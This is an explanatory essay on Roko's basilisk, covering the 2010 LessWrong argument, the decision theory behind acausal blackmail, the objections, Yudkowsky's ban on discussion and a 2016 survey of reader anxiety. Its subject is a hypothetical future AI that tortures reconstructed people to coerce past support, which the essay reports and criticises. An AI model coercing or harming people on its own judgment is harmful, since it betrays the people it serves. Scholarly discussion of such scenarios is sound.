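# Roko's basilisk: its public reception and what it taught people who warn about extreme suffering

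## What Roko argued and why most readers rejected it

Roko's basilisk is an argument about artificial intelligence that a user called Roko posted in July 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion site that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. Roko argued that a future AI, built with good intentions and working as its designers hoped, might punish people who had known it could exist and had done too little to help create it. The AI would have a reason to do this because people who foresaw the punishment would work harder, and it would then exist sooner. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned discussion of it, and the story then spread far beyond the site.

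The argument later became known as Roko's basilisk. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and in David Langford's 1988 science fiction story "BLIT", an image destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. The name suited Roko's argument because the threat was supposed to fall only on people who had heard the argument. That would make it an information hazard, which is information that can harm people once they know it or pass it on, even if it is true.

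Roko's basilisk is the best-known punishment scenario, a story in which a future AI harms people, or copies of them, to influence what people do now. Such stories are related to the study of suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of events that would cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Roko's post had a narrower subject, the fate of a small group of charitable donors, and it relied on two of Yudkowsky's ideas that its first readers already knew.

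Those readers belonged to what people now call the rationalist community, which formed around LessWrong and related blogs. Many were interested in Yudkowsky's research institute, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute wanted to ensure that the first AI to far surpass human intelligence would be "friendly", meaning that it would preserve what humans value.

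In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had tried to answer what such an AI should aim for. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but not get him the diamond. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wished to be, and should act where those improved wishes agree. He called the result coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In 2010 CEV was still under consideration as the goal of a friendly AI, and Roko's argument targeted it.

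### Cooperation with a copy, and threats from the future

Roko also borrowed from decision theory, the study of what it means to choose well. Under the standard account, causal decision theory, an agent compares its options by what each would physically cause. This can leave both players worse off in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. In the version on the basilisk page of the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for technical work on AI, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does ($15 against $10, or $1 against nothing), so two players who reason this way each get $1 instead of $10.

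If the other player is an exact copy of the first, both will make the same move. The only possible results are then $10 each or $1 each, and cooperation looks plainly better. Causal decision theory still recommends defection, because neither copy's choice causes the other's, and many philosophers accept that. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a review of a later theory in Yudkowsky's line of work, describes a woman and her clone facing the same kind of choice. On the orthodox analysis, they each serve five years in prison if they are rational, while two irrational players would each serve one.

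*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), a MIRI paper, took the opposite view. It added that cooperating also seems prudent against an imperfect copy that will match one's move 90% of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperation is then worth $9 on average (0.9 × $10) and defection $2.40 (0.9 × $1 plus 0.1 × $15). Defection is worth more only when the match rate is below 62.5%. The better choice therefore depends heavily on how closely the two agents' choices match, which also matters for the basilisk.

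Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, offered a general rule for such cases. An agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in copies of the agent and in other people's accurate predictions of it. The rule also covers Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would leave the second box. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, since the contents are already settled, and finds the closed one empty. An agent using timeless decision theory (TDT) takes only the closed box and gets the million. Yudkowsky pointed out that even a causal reasoner would bind itself to take one box if it had the chance before the prediction. Binding oneself in this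 way is called precommitment, and the action one commits to may be one that there is no reason to take when the time comes. A TDT agent behaves much as if it had already made the useful precommitments.

That ability helps two agents who want to cooperate, but it also seems to let one threaten the other across time. The Alignment Forum page illustrates this with Alice, who lives first, and Bob, who lives later. Bob's program gives Alice things she likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has read the program before Bob exists, so if she is certain that he will exist, she has a reason to pay.

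The threat would fail if Bob reasoned causally. By the time he runs, Alice has either paid or not, so punishing her would leave him worse off and change nothing, and Alice could see this by reading his code. But if Bob uses TDT, he can treat Alice's accurate model of him as a copy of himself that ran earlier. His decision then also determines what she foresaw, which affected whether she paid. This is acausal blackmail, a threat meant to work because the target predicts the threatener, with no message or cause passing between them.

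According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, which is hostile to LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong had already described acausal blackmail on LessWrong in March 2010 as an implication of TDT. Roko applied the idea to the AI that SIAI hoped to see built.

### The post of 23 July 2010

On 22 July, Roko had written about a problem among SIAI's donors. People who think the institute's work is the most important in the world will want to give it everything, at the expense of their families and partners, and some donors' partners had threatened to leave over the money. His post of 23 July, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", proposed a solution. The punishment argument was only one part of this post, which was odder as a whole.

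In the central passage, which both RationalWiki and the Alignment Forum page reproduce, Roko raised the "ominous possibility" that if humanity's transition to superintelligent AI went well, the resulting AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but had given less than their entire disposable income to reducing them. (Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.) People who had ignored the subject would be safe and could enjoy a world of plenty, but the same world might be a "living hell" for a large share of those who had tried to help, perhaps the less generous half. Giving more out of fear might not protect them, because Roko thought the AI would be even more likely to single out people who had reasoned this way. He called the arrangement unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

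Laid out in steps, with the assumptions that LessWrong readers would have supplied for themselves, the argument runs as follows.

1. People may one day build a superintelligent AI that pursues CEV and has the power to shape the whole future.
2. Many people die or suffer every day that this AI does not exist, so by its own values it would prefer that people in the past had done more to create it safely and soon.
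3. Some people alive now know this, and can predict how such an AI would reason.
4. The AI uses TDT or something like it, so a policy of punishing can influence those people through their predictions, before the AI exists.
5. The AI can reconstruct the people who knew and gave too little, most of them perhaps long dead, and a punished copy of you counts as you. You therefore have a selfish reason to fear what happens to it.
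6. The good that the extra donations do outweighs the harm of the punishment.
7. Such an AI would therefore punish those who knew and held back.

Roko proposed that individual donors buy a lottery ticket. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky and many of his readers favoured, everything that can happen does happen in some branch, so anyone who buys a ticket wins in some branch. A donor who firmly resolved beforehand to give the winnings to AI research would have kept their side of the bargain for the price of the ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

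Most retellings reverse Roko's conclusion about AI design. He took the argument as a reason against building an AI of that kind at all, not as a reason for readers to help build it to save themselves. In the comments, he asked for CEV to be replaced by "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" ("x-risk" means existential risk). His reasoning works as a reductio, in which a supposedly benevolent design must be wrong if it would torture its own supporters.

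### When a threat would pay

Steps 4 and 6 carry most of the weight, and a little arithmetic shows what they require. Let *V* be the value to the AI of one more person helping, *C* the cost to it of punishing one person who refuses, *p* the share of informed people who would help without any threat, and *q* the share who help when they foresee one. A policy of threatening and punishing pays only if

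(*q* − *p*) × *V* > (1 − *q*) × *C*.

The left side is the extra help the threat produces, and the right side is the resources used to carry it out on everyone who still refuses. The table uses illustrative values of 1,000 for *V*, 10 for *C* and 10% for *p*. All amounts are averages per informed person.

| Case | Share who help | Gain from extra help | Cost of punishing | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
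| The threat moves some people, and the AI punishes refusers | 15% | 50 | 8.5 | +41.5 |
| People ignore the threat, and the AI punishes refusers | 10% | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| The threat moves some people, and the AI punishes nobody | 15% | 50 | 0 | +50 |

In the first case Roko's worry looks reasonable. The threat does not have to frighten many people, since with these values it breaks even once the share of helpers reaches about 10.9%, a rise of less than one percentage point. But if informed people behave exactly as they would have without the threat, every punishment is a pure loss, and an AI that can predict them accurately has no reason to adopt the policy. The last case raises a separate difficulty, because the AI does best of all if people believe in the punishment and it never happens.

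### The objections

Most LessWrong users who read the argument rejected it, and the two fullest accounts agree on this despite coming from opposite camps. The Alignment Forum page reports that users broadly rejected the argument at the time and grew more sceptical afterwards. RationalWiki's editors write that some readers were convinced and badly upset, but also that the deleted comments contained extensive refutations.

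Many commenters objected that the AI would have no reason to follow through. Once it exists, torturing people cannot change whether they donated, and it uses up resources without furthering any plan. In a 2014 Reddit comment, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle, since the future cannot cause the past. He also recognized that the objection assumes causal decision theory, which anyone who thinks two copies of an agent should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma has already partly given up. Yudkowsky held that view of the dilemma himself, and for readers who shared it, the objection was not enough to refute Roko's argument.

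Yudkowsky's main argument in 2014 was that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to set themselves up as a target, even if they were trying to. Agents who cooperate acausally need to know a great deal about each other. LessWrong's *Acausal trade*, a reference page on the cooperative version of the idea, describes agents who cooperate because each knows that the other can somehow predict it very well. Alice had read Bob's source code, but nobody has read the code of a superintelligence that does not exist. RationalWiki's editors compare a human modelling a superintelligence to an ant modelling a human.

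People's poor knowledge of the AI also gives it a reason to bluff. Yudkowsky compared carrying out the punishment to cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, and skipping it to defecting. The AI would prefer to be believed and then save the resources that punishing would take, as in the last row of the table. A person in 2010 could rule out a bluff only by predicting the AI well enough to tell whether it would really punish. Without that ability, people's fears stay the same whatever the AI later does, so punishing gains it no extra help. This seems the strongest objection, because it holds even if TDT is right and some people are frightened enough to obey.

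Yudkowsky said he knew of other obstacles and was withholding them in case the one he had described turned out to be flawed. He thought experts on an information hazard should not discuss it at all, even to explain why it fails. Outsiders cannot evaluate the arguments he withheld, but the one he gave does not depend on them.

Another reply is to adopt a policy of refusing to give in to threats. Yudkowsky had already written in his first angry response in 2010 that it was sensible to accept beneficial acausal trades and "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". Soares and Fallenstein later made the idea precise with an example. An AI researcher who can predict a stock-trading program perfectly has written a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only when quite sure of payment. A program that reasons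 causally will pay once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, and the researcher foresees this and releases it. If the program would refuse to pay, the researcher foresees that too and never makes the demand.

Refusing blackmail works less well when the blackmailer makes mistakes. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which presents TDT's successor, gives an example in which an agent called Fiona faces a demand for $1,000. If she is the sort of agent who pays, the demand always comes and she always loses $1,000. If she is the sort who refuses, the blackmailer misjudges her 0.09% of the time, and she loses $900 on average. These figures imply threatened damage of $1 million, so paying would be cheaper if the error rate were above 0.1%. A blackmailer who predicts badly is therefore harder to deter. In Roko's scenario, however, the threat depends on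 the AI and the person predicting each other, and an AI that cannot tell who will refuse also has trouble making an accurate copy of them to punish.

In a comment on a different problem, Yudkowsky gave an example of a policy that makes threats unprofitable. Someone demands $6 from a shared sum when $5 would be fair, and both sides get nothing if the demand is refused. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly under 5/6. The demand then brings in a little less than $5 on average, so the greedy party does no better than by asking for the fair share. Nobody has turned this kind of reasoning into a general proof. The Alignment Forum page lists defining a blackmail-free equilibrium among the unsolved problems of decision theory, and adds that nobody has formally shown TDT-like theories to be vulnerable to blackmail either. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper left formally stating its algorithm for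 later, so when Roko posted, there was no finished theory from which to derive an answer.

Other critics disputed Roko's assumptions about the AI's values. Yudkowsky said he had never thought a CEV-based AI would torture people for failing to help it, since torture and blackmail are contrary to what most people value. His 2004 text partly supports him. Under its rules, the AI would need much wider agreement to impose a specific outcome than to prevent one, and strong objections from a minority could outweigh a vague preference of the majority. A plan to torture donors would be unlikely to pass that test. Roko could reply that a calculation of lives saved might persuade even humanity's wiser selves, and nobody can check what CEV would conclude. Yet the two men were closer on what to do than their quarrel suggests. Yudkowsky also wrote that if he had expected some design to behave this way,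 he "would just build a different AI instead", which is what Roko was asking for.

The claim about copies has also drawn objections. RationalWiki's editors argue that the AI would need a vast amount of data that no longer exists about people who have died, and that a copy being tortured is already having experiences the original never had. Someone who does not regard the copy as themselves has no selfish reason to fear its torture. But Roko was writing for altruists, who might be moved by the copy's suffering even if they thought of it as a stranger.

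Finally, there is no reason to consider only one AI. Yudkowsky said in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably suppose an AI with the opposite demands. One possible AI punishes people who failed to help create it. Another might punish those who did help, like the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which torments the last humans out of hatred for its makers. A third might punish anyone who gives in to threats. Without a reason to think one of these AIs is more likely than the others, the conflicting threats give no guidance on what to do.

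### The likeness to Pascal's wager

This last objection is much older than the basilisk. In the seventeenth century the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as though God exists. A believer loses some time and effort if God doesn't exist but gains heaven if he does. Since the possible gain is infinite, even a small probability of God's existence is enough. The usual reply, known as the "many gods" objection, is that some other god might punish exactly those who believe out of calculation.

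Roko's argument similarly sets a modest probability of enormous harm against a sacrifice that the person can choose to make now. But its stakes are finite, which makes it closer to what philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits this finite version to Yudkowsky in 2007 and Nick Bostrom in 2009, and illustrates it with an AI that cares only about paperclips. A stranger threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources. If the AI simply multiplies probabilities by stakes, a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real may be enough to make it comply.

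Showing that the basilisk is improbable does not quite settle the matter, because a person can multiply a small probability by a long enough torture and still be frightened. The argument needs all of its premises, and six independent premises with an even chance each would all be true only about 1.6% of the time. A few months after the post, Roko himself wrote of odds more like 1 in 500. The objections about bluffing and rival AIs are stronger because, if they are right, obeying does not lower the expected harm, however large the harm may be.

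Roko's argument also differs from Pascal's wager in two important ways. Pascal offered an infinite reward, while Roko's donors could hope at best to be left alone in return for all their spare money. Roko's AI would also exist only if people built it, so the people under threat could remove the threat together by building something else, as Roko recommended. Pascal's gambler has no such option, because God's existence doesn't depend on anyone's bet. In 2020, according to RationalWiki, Roko himself compared his argument to Pascal's wager and said that the many-gods objection applies to both.

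## The deletion and the five-year ban on LessWrong

Yudkowsky ended LessWrong's discussion of Roko's post of 23 July 2010 after only a few hours. He began with a furious comment in the thread, quoting Roko's remark that someone at SIAI was worried enough about the idea to have terrible nightmares. He called Roko an idiot and told him in capital letters not to think in detail about superintelligences that might be deciding whether to blackmail him.

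In the comment, which survives on the Alignment Forum page, Yudkowsky said he removed the post to avoid giving people "horrible nightmares" and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to carry out their threats. The second reason applied only to people who could predict such an AI in detail. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew enough to succeed, and he wasn't sure that he knew enough himself. But he also wrote that it takes real cleverness to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and that he was disheartened to see someone do so and then fail to keep quiet. Readers could easily conclude that he thought Roko had found a real danger.

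According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours. He left a notice in which he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it were false, "which is hopefully the case". He told users to stop discussing the topic and warned that he would remove any comment about it. He justified the ban by the harm to readers and did not mention superintelligences, but the word "hopefully" left people unsure what he believed.

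Yudkowsky had banned the topic but not Roko, who left anyway and deleted everything else he had written on the site. Roko had been a prolific and respected contributor, so the deletions left gaps in many old discussions. He returned briefly in December and wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of the ideas that led him to the post.

### Protests from users

Users complained in LessWrong's open thread for July 2010, a page for general conversation. One wanted the post restored and said that in Roko's place they would have been very angry. Several objected to the reasoning behind the ban. They argued that nobody could say whether a blog post raised or lowered the chance of an AI going wrong, let alone by how much. Deleting the post might also do harm by making the community look paranoid, which would make it harder to persuade anyone that AI was risky. They also objected that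 a small chance of an enormous disaster could be used to justify almost any action. One user asked what would stop people who reasoned this way from killing a million others if their estimates supported it.

Other users defended the deletion. Some who had read the post thought it was dangerous, and one warned newcomers that the thread would make them curious but that they should stop reading anyway. A user who had missed the post asked what deleting it could achieve when anyone could repost it elsewhere. Another already had a copy of everything on LessWrong, including comments that Yudkowsky had deleted.

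The dispute resumed in December 2010, in a thread called *Best career models for doing research?*. The discussion moved from academic jobs to the banned post, and comments began to disappear. The site did not notify the commenters, who could still see their own comments. One user, puzzled that nobody had replied to their comment, checked and found that other people could no longer see it. The user had asked in that comment for a warning and a chance to edit it if it went too far.

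Users disagreed about how much this mattered. One, a lawyer, thought a blog owner's deletions were trivial compared with government censorship, because there are plenty of other places to publish online. Others replied that they had expected people on LessWrong to answer bad arguments, and that they trusted the site less after finding out otherwise.

### A threat to raise existential risk

The strangest protest came from a user called waitingforgodel, who had announced a precommitment in the autumn to raise existential risk by 0.0001% each time Yudkowsky censored a post or comment. On 10 December 2010, in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, the user reported doing so about 20 minutes after a deletion. ("Karma" is the score LessWrong users give each other by voting.) The method was to send emails, and perhaps make phone calls, in support of a law that conservatives would readily endorse and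 that would supposedly make a friendly AI less likely. According to RationalWiki, the emails were to go to right-wing bloggers. Readers voted the post down to −75.

They also calculated the expected deaths. A rise of 0.0001% is one chance in a million, so with 6.79 billion people alive at the time, it means 6,790 deaths on average, not counting anyone who might have lived later. If the claim was true, waitingforgodel had done something monstrous over a deleted comment. Another user thought a few emails would change the risk by at most 10⁻¹⁵, a billionth of what waitingforgodel claimed. That estimate seems much closer to the truth, but it means the threat was empty.

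This threat worked much like the one in Roko's post, since waitingforgodel had promised to do harm in order to change someone else's behaviour. The user denied that it was blackmail and compared it to a fine for driving without a seat belt. One commenter pointed out that a fine is roughly in proportion to the offence and falls on the offender, and that voters can replace the politicians who set it. None of this applied to one forum user endangering the whole world. Yudkowsky ignored the threat, as he had recommended doing with acausal blackmail. The threat hurt the case against the ban, because users who shared waitingforgodel's dislike of censorship now had to explain that they did not share the user's methods.

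### How the argument got its name, and how the ban ended

For months, LessWrong users called the deleted post "the Forbidden Post". A commenter on the original had already noticed the idea's likeness to David Langford's deadly image, and by December people were calling it a basilisk. RationalWiki's editors trace the full name "Roko's basilisk" to a comment by the user cousin_it on 13 February 2011. Citing Google's figures, they date the rise in searches for the name to late 2012, more than two years after the deletion.

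During the ban, people on LessWrong discussed the subject in hints, and moderators occasionally deleted so many comments that pages were full of "comment deleted" markers. About two and a half years after the post, Yudkowsky opened a Reddit thread for uncensored discussion and debated the basilisk there. By November 2014 the rule had loosened on LessWrong too. A thread called *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, about a webcomic that had joked about the basilisk, drew 234 comments, many of which openly discussed the argument and the ban. In October 2015 the site confirmed that the ban was no longer in effect and published a page explaining Roko's argument. Moderators could still delete discussions of poor quality.

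### Yudkowsky's case for the ban

Yudkowsky gave his fullest explanation on Reddit in 2014. He said that Roko's post had caught him by surprise and that he was shocked Roko had promptly published an idea he believed would lead future AIs to torture people for thinking it. This complaint applied whether or not the idea was correct, because Roko had exposed his readers to something he himself thought was dangerous.

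Yudkowsky also said he had never thought Roko's version might be right. He set aside the part about CEV and considered the whole family of similar scenarios. He feared that some unknown variant might survive the obvious objections, and that if one did, it could only harm the people who thought about it. He compared publishing such an idea to what the villains do in Langford's story, where they spray the deadly image on walls in the hope that strangers will look.

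Some of what he wrote in 2010 supports this account. In his angry comment, he suggested that a friendly AI should act to cancel the effects of blackmail, which would make little sense if he thought a friendly AI would be the blackmailer. In December 2010 he wrote that he had deleted the post "strictly to protect readers" and that he had known about "this class of basilisks" since about 2004 or 2005, so he was already thinking about a family of ideas long before he had a reputation to repair. But he did not plainly tell readers in the angry comment that Roko was wrong, and they could not have known that he was talking about unnamed variants.

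His argument depends on the claim that discussing the idea had no benefit. If that is true, and deleting the post does no harm, then even a minute chance that the post is harmful justifies deleting it. One user defended the ban on the same grounds in December 2010, reasoning that the information would probably change nothing, but might do terrible harm and could not do comparable good.

But there were possible benefits. Roko was criticizing a design that SIAI was still considering, and if he was right, the institute's supporters needed to know. A user who had never seen the post suggested that if humans could stumble on such a dangerous idea, an AI might too, and it would be better to find a solution beforehand. Yudkowsky replied that the user had misunderstood. Elsewhere in the thread, he insisted that only people working directly on the code of a self-improving AI had a legitimate reason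 to think about the matter. He did not consider it a hard research problem and wanted no help with it.

Deleting the post also had drawbacks, which users pointed out within days. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that he had seen no reason not to delete it, so he seems to have given these drawbacks little or no weight at the time. This was the main flaw in his reasoning. A small chance of harm to readers might still have justified removing the post, but he needed to weigh it against the damage to the site's reputation and to users' trust, and against the possibility that a ban would bring the idea to more people.

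Yudkowsky admitted that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko, called him an idiot and deleted the post, and wrote that he should have made it absolutely clear that he did not believe Roko's conclusion. RationalWiki's editors quote him calling the removal "a huge mistake". A researcher who had discussed related problems with Roko had already conceded in late 2010 that the deletion led more people to read and think about the idea, and reported that Yudkowsky also recognized the mistake.

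Yudkowsky mostly regretted how he had handled the post. He still defended the rule that people should not spread possible information hazards, and he did not become much more cautious about deleting things. Earlier in 2014 he had banned people from LessWrong's Facebook group without warning, including several who had joined threads about a magazine article on the basilisk. When one of them raised this in the webcomic thread, Yudkowsky replied that he had been clearing out stupid comments in general and that people mocking the basilisk were a legitimate target. Another user answered that he should have learned from the basilisk that censorship has downsides.

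### Did the ban spread the argument?

Most accounts of the affair treat it as a case of the Streisand effect, in which a visible attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. The basic explanation is plausible. Hundreds of odd forum posts are forgotten, but this one had led the site's founder to shout and then ban the subject, which made people curious. LessWrong users could not explain the argument or why they rejected it, so outsiders had to judge it by the alarm they could see. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous wiki editor wrote that LessWrong was suppressing an idea too horrible to know about, and assured readers that "they really do believe that".

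This inference became common, and the ban made it hard to correct. According to the Alignment Forum page, none of the sources claiming that LessWrong users took the basilisk seriously had offered any evidence other than the site's moderation. The ban therefore did damage both by drawing attention to the argument and by making its critics on LessWrong look like believers.

It is harder to show that the argument would have stayed obscure without the ban. The best evidence is what happened to similar posts. RationalWiki's editors, who have no reason to favor LessWrong, write that users often posted silly extrapolations of the site's ideas and that other users nearly always voted them down and ignored them. Stuart Armstrong's March 2010 post on acausal blackmail never became famous either. But Armstrong had not told his readers that they might be tortured. Roko's post would have made a good horror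 story under any moderation policy, and people kept retelling it after the ban ended.

The timing also suggests that the deletion alone did not make the argument famous. Searches rose about two years later, when the story had a catchy name and discussion of it was still banned on LessWrong. The figures are a crude guide, since nobody could have searched for "Roko's basilisk" before the name existed, but they fit a slow spread through other websites better than a rush of curious readers in July 2010. If so, keeping the ban for years probably did more harm than deleting the post.

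When LessWrong confirmed the end of the ban in 2015, one user disputed the usual lesson that censorship backfires. The user argued that people hear about censorship only when it fails, so famous failures cannot show that it usually does. If moderators removed 1,000 posts and 990 disappeared unnoticed, outsiders would hear about only some of the other ten, all of them failures. The user's example was a program on Reddit's technology forum that had removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Another commenter mentioned a Reddit user who had posted for three years without realizing that the site was hiding the posts from everyone else. A sceptic replied that such cases were extreme, since active users who never get a reply will eventually become suspicious and check from another account.

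The point about selection is correct, so the basilisk is poor evidence about how often suppression works. But the point does little to defend this ban. The successful suppressions were all silent, while Yudkowsky removed a well-known user's post after shouting at him in front of its readers. LessWrong ran on Reddit's software and could hide comments quietly, but by December 2010 users were watching for this. One of them, waitingforgodel, was using software to detect deletions and planned a website to list them as they happened.

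The Alignment Forum page draws a suitably narrow lesson, that people who hold a serious information hazard should be careful about suppressing it visibly. It quotes a paper on information hazards, which advises that the best response is often "no response". The page adds that the basilisk was an isolated and unusual incident, and that strong conclusions would require looking at other cases.

### What a quieter response could have looked like

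Yudkowsky could have written to Roko privately. According to one user in the July open thread, Roko came to agree after some discussion that spreading the idea was dangerous, so he might well have withdrawn the post himself. A private message would not have guaranteed secrecy, because some people had already read the post and at least one user was keeping copies, but it would have avoided an angry comment that people could quote and an official ban that needed explaining.

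In December 2010, users suggested alternatives to the ban. People could put warnings on posts about upsetting subjects or write them in rot13, a simple code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. Anyone can decode it in seconds, but nobody reads it by accident. This would have protected readers who wanted to avoid the subject while leaving the objections available to those who had already seen it. Many of those objections were in the deleted comments, so the ban also hid arguments that could have reassured readers.

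The user who wrote LessWrong's 2015 announcement thought the response had been wrong whether or not the argument was potentially dangerous. Scolding Roko in public was reckless if somebody might repair his argument and make it work. If nobody could, there was little point in continuing to ban the topic, and the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards.

By the time of the webcomic thread in 2014, secrecy was no longer possible and users were discussing damage control. One drafted an amused reply for Yudkowsky, admitting that he had overreacted and that everyone else had then overreacted to him. Another wanted a single page that explained the argument and the mistake in plain words, without sarcasm or hurt feelings. Someone proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI. Another user doubted that any approach would work, because critics would treat silence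 as concealment and a joke as a lack of remorse.

Yudkowsky had just tried a different approach in a Reddit discussion of the webcomic, where he posted a long attack on RationalWiki, which the comic had not mentioned. The forum's moderators removed the post for breaking their rule about being nice, and later restored an edited version. The plain explanatory page appeared on LessWrong in October 2015. By then RationalWiki had been the main source on the affair for several years.

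## Readers who were frightened, and how they were answered

Yudkowsky had justified the ban by the harm that Roko's post did to readers. Some readers were certainly frightened, and a few stayed frightened for months or years, but nobody has a reliable count of them. The evidence is a few personal reports, guesses by people who knew LessWrong well, and one survey. Most of it concerns distress rather than belief, and some of the most worried readers said they knew the argument was silly.

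### Personal reports and guesses

The earliest case is an anonymous SIAI associate who, according to Roko, had nightmares. Roko was an intern at the institute when he reported this, so he was in a position to know. But he was also using the story to show that the threat could motivate people, and nobody else has described the case. The associate was already afraid before Roko's post, so the nightmares are not evidence that the post did harm.

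Yudkowsky's ban notice is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds, because he did not say how many readers had suffered psychological damage or what had happened to them. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, some commenters complained that reading the post had made their punishment more likely, so a few people took it seriously that day. But Yudkowsky posted the notice within four hours, too soon for anyone to tell a bad scare from lasting damage. In 2014 he wrote that "nobody has actually been bitten by it". He seems to have meant that nobody had become the target of a real threat, so people could still have been upset.

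Roko's own statement of regret is the best single report, because it is first-hand and detailed. He regretted the ideas behind his post, and in December 2010 he wished he had never found the link that first led him to transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome human limits through technology. He wrote that he had come across ways to inflict great "potential self-harm" through brief moments of carelessness or stupidity. He did not consider his odds of about 1 in 500 very small, and he apparently believed that he might have put himself in danger. But he wrote this after being publicly scolded and leaving the site, and it is impossible to say how much of his unhappiness came from the argument itself.

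RationalWiki's editors received emails from distressed LessWrong readers who wanted help with an idea they could not discuss on LessWrong. The editor who started the basilisk article later said that these readers were obsessing over the idea even though they knew it was silly. Answering them individually took too much work, so the editor wrote the article, and the emails stopped. This is first-hand evidence that several people suffered, though the editor did not say how many.

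Clear statements of belief are rarer. RationalWiki's editors quote Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of MIRI, who wrote in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the basilisk seriously. They also report that some LessWrong users tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives so that no AI could copy them. But the writer Gwern, a LessWrong user, reported that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously", and found it funny that outsiders described the victims so confidently without knowing any. Another user guessed that fewer than ten people believed the argument, and that Yudkowsky's reaction had led a larger group to avoid the subject just in case. These were informed guesses, but the ban gave believers a reason to keep quiet.

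### The 2016 survey

The only figures come from the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, which also covered people who had moved from LessWrong to related blogs and groups. It ran from 24 March to 1 May and had 3,083 respondents, according to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016). Its organisers included a long section on the basilisk because they thought one or two questions would leave too much room for speculation.

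| Question | Yes | Intermediate answer | No | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you know what Roko's Basilisk thought experiment is?" | 73.2% | 7.6% had only heard of it | 19.2% | 2,077 |
| "Do you think Roko's argument for the Basilisk is correct?" | 5.1% | 23.1% said yes, but that its conclusions do not apply for other reasons | 71.8% | 1,469 |
| "Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk?" | 8.8% | 11.8% said yes, but only because they worry about everything | 79.4% | 1,606 |
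| "Are you currently worrying about the Basilisk?" | 1.8% | 3.7% said yes, but only because they worry about everything | 94.5% | 1,611 |

The 5.1% who called the argument correct were 75 people, far more than the guess of fewer than ten. The figure is probably too high, since eight of the 75 had said they did not know what the basilisk was. A few percent of people will agree to almost anything on a survey, and the organiser regretted not checking for this by asking whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus. Only 48% of the 75 said that such thought experiments were dangerous because of decision theory, a view that anyone who fully accepted Roko's argument should hold. That leaves about 36 people, or 2.5% of those who answered. Some believers may have hidden their views, but only eight people skipped the first question in the basilisk section and then answered the question right after the section.

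Most of the worry was brief. Of the 1,518 people who gave the longest time they had spent worrying, 714 had not worried at all, 711 had worried for an hour or less, and 93 had worried for a day or more. Thirteen of these 93, or 0.9% of everyone who answered, had worried for at least a month, and five for more than a year. The published analysis gives 93.8% as the share of worriers who worried for no more than an hour, but this figure includes people who never worried. Without them the share is 88%. The answers also conflict, because 804 people reported some time spent worrying but only 331 said they had ever felt anxious. Many respondents probably counted a few seconds of unease as worry, so the longer durations are better evidence of distress.

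Survey respondents with autism were more likely to have felt anxious about the basilisk, and those with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more likely. This suggests that the argument mostly hurt people who were already vulnerable to anxiety, although the survey could not show what caused what.

Believers in the basilisk and people who had worried about it were each about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI, which critics had accused of profiting from the fear. But the believers' donations totalled $6,601, about 5% of all donations, roughly in line with their share of respondents. The organiser suspected that people who could worry about the basilisk were probably worried about AI in general and donated for that reason, but the survey could not separate that motive from fear of the basilisk.

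The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages cannot represent the whole community, let alone everyone who has heard the argument. Men made up 83.5% of the sample, and most respondents were in their twenties or thirties, according to *Calibration Question And Probability Question Analysis*, another part of the results. Fewer than half of respondents answered the question about whether the argument was correct. The survey probably missed people who had left the community because the idea frightened them, and people who read about it in the press and never joined. It could not include anyone who learned of the argument after 2016.

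### Later cases and clinical research

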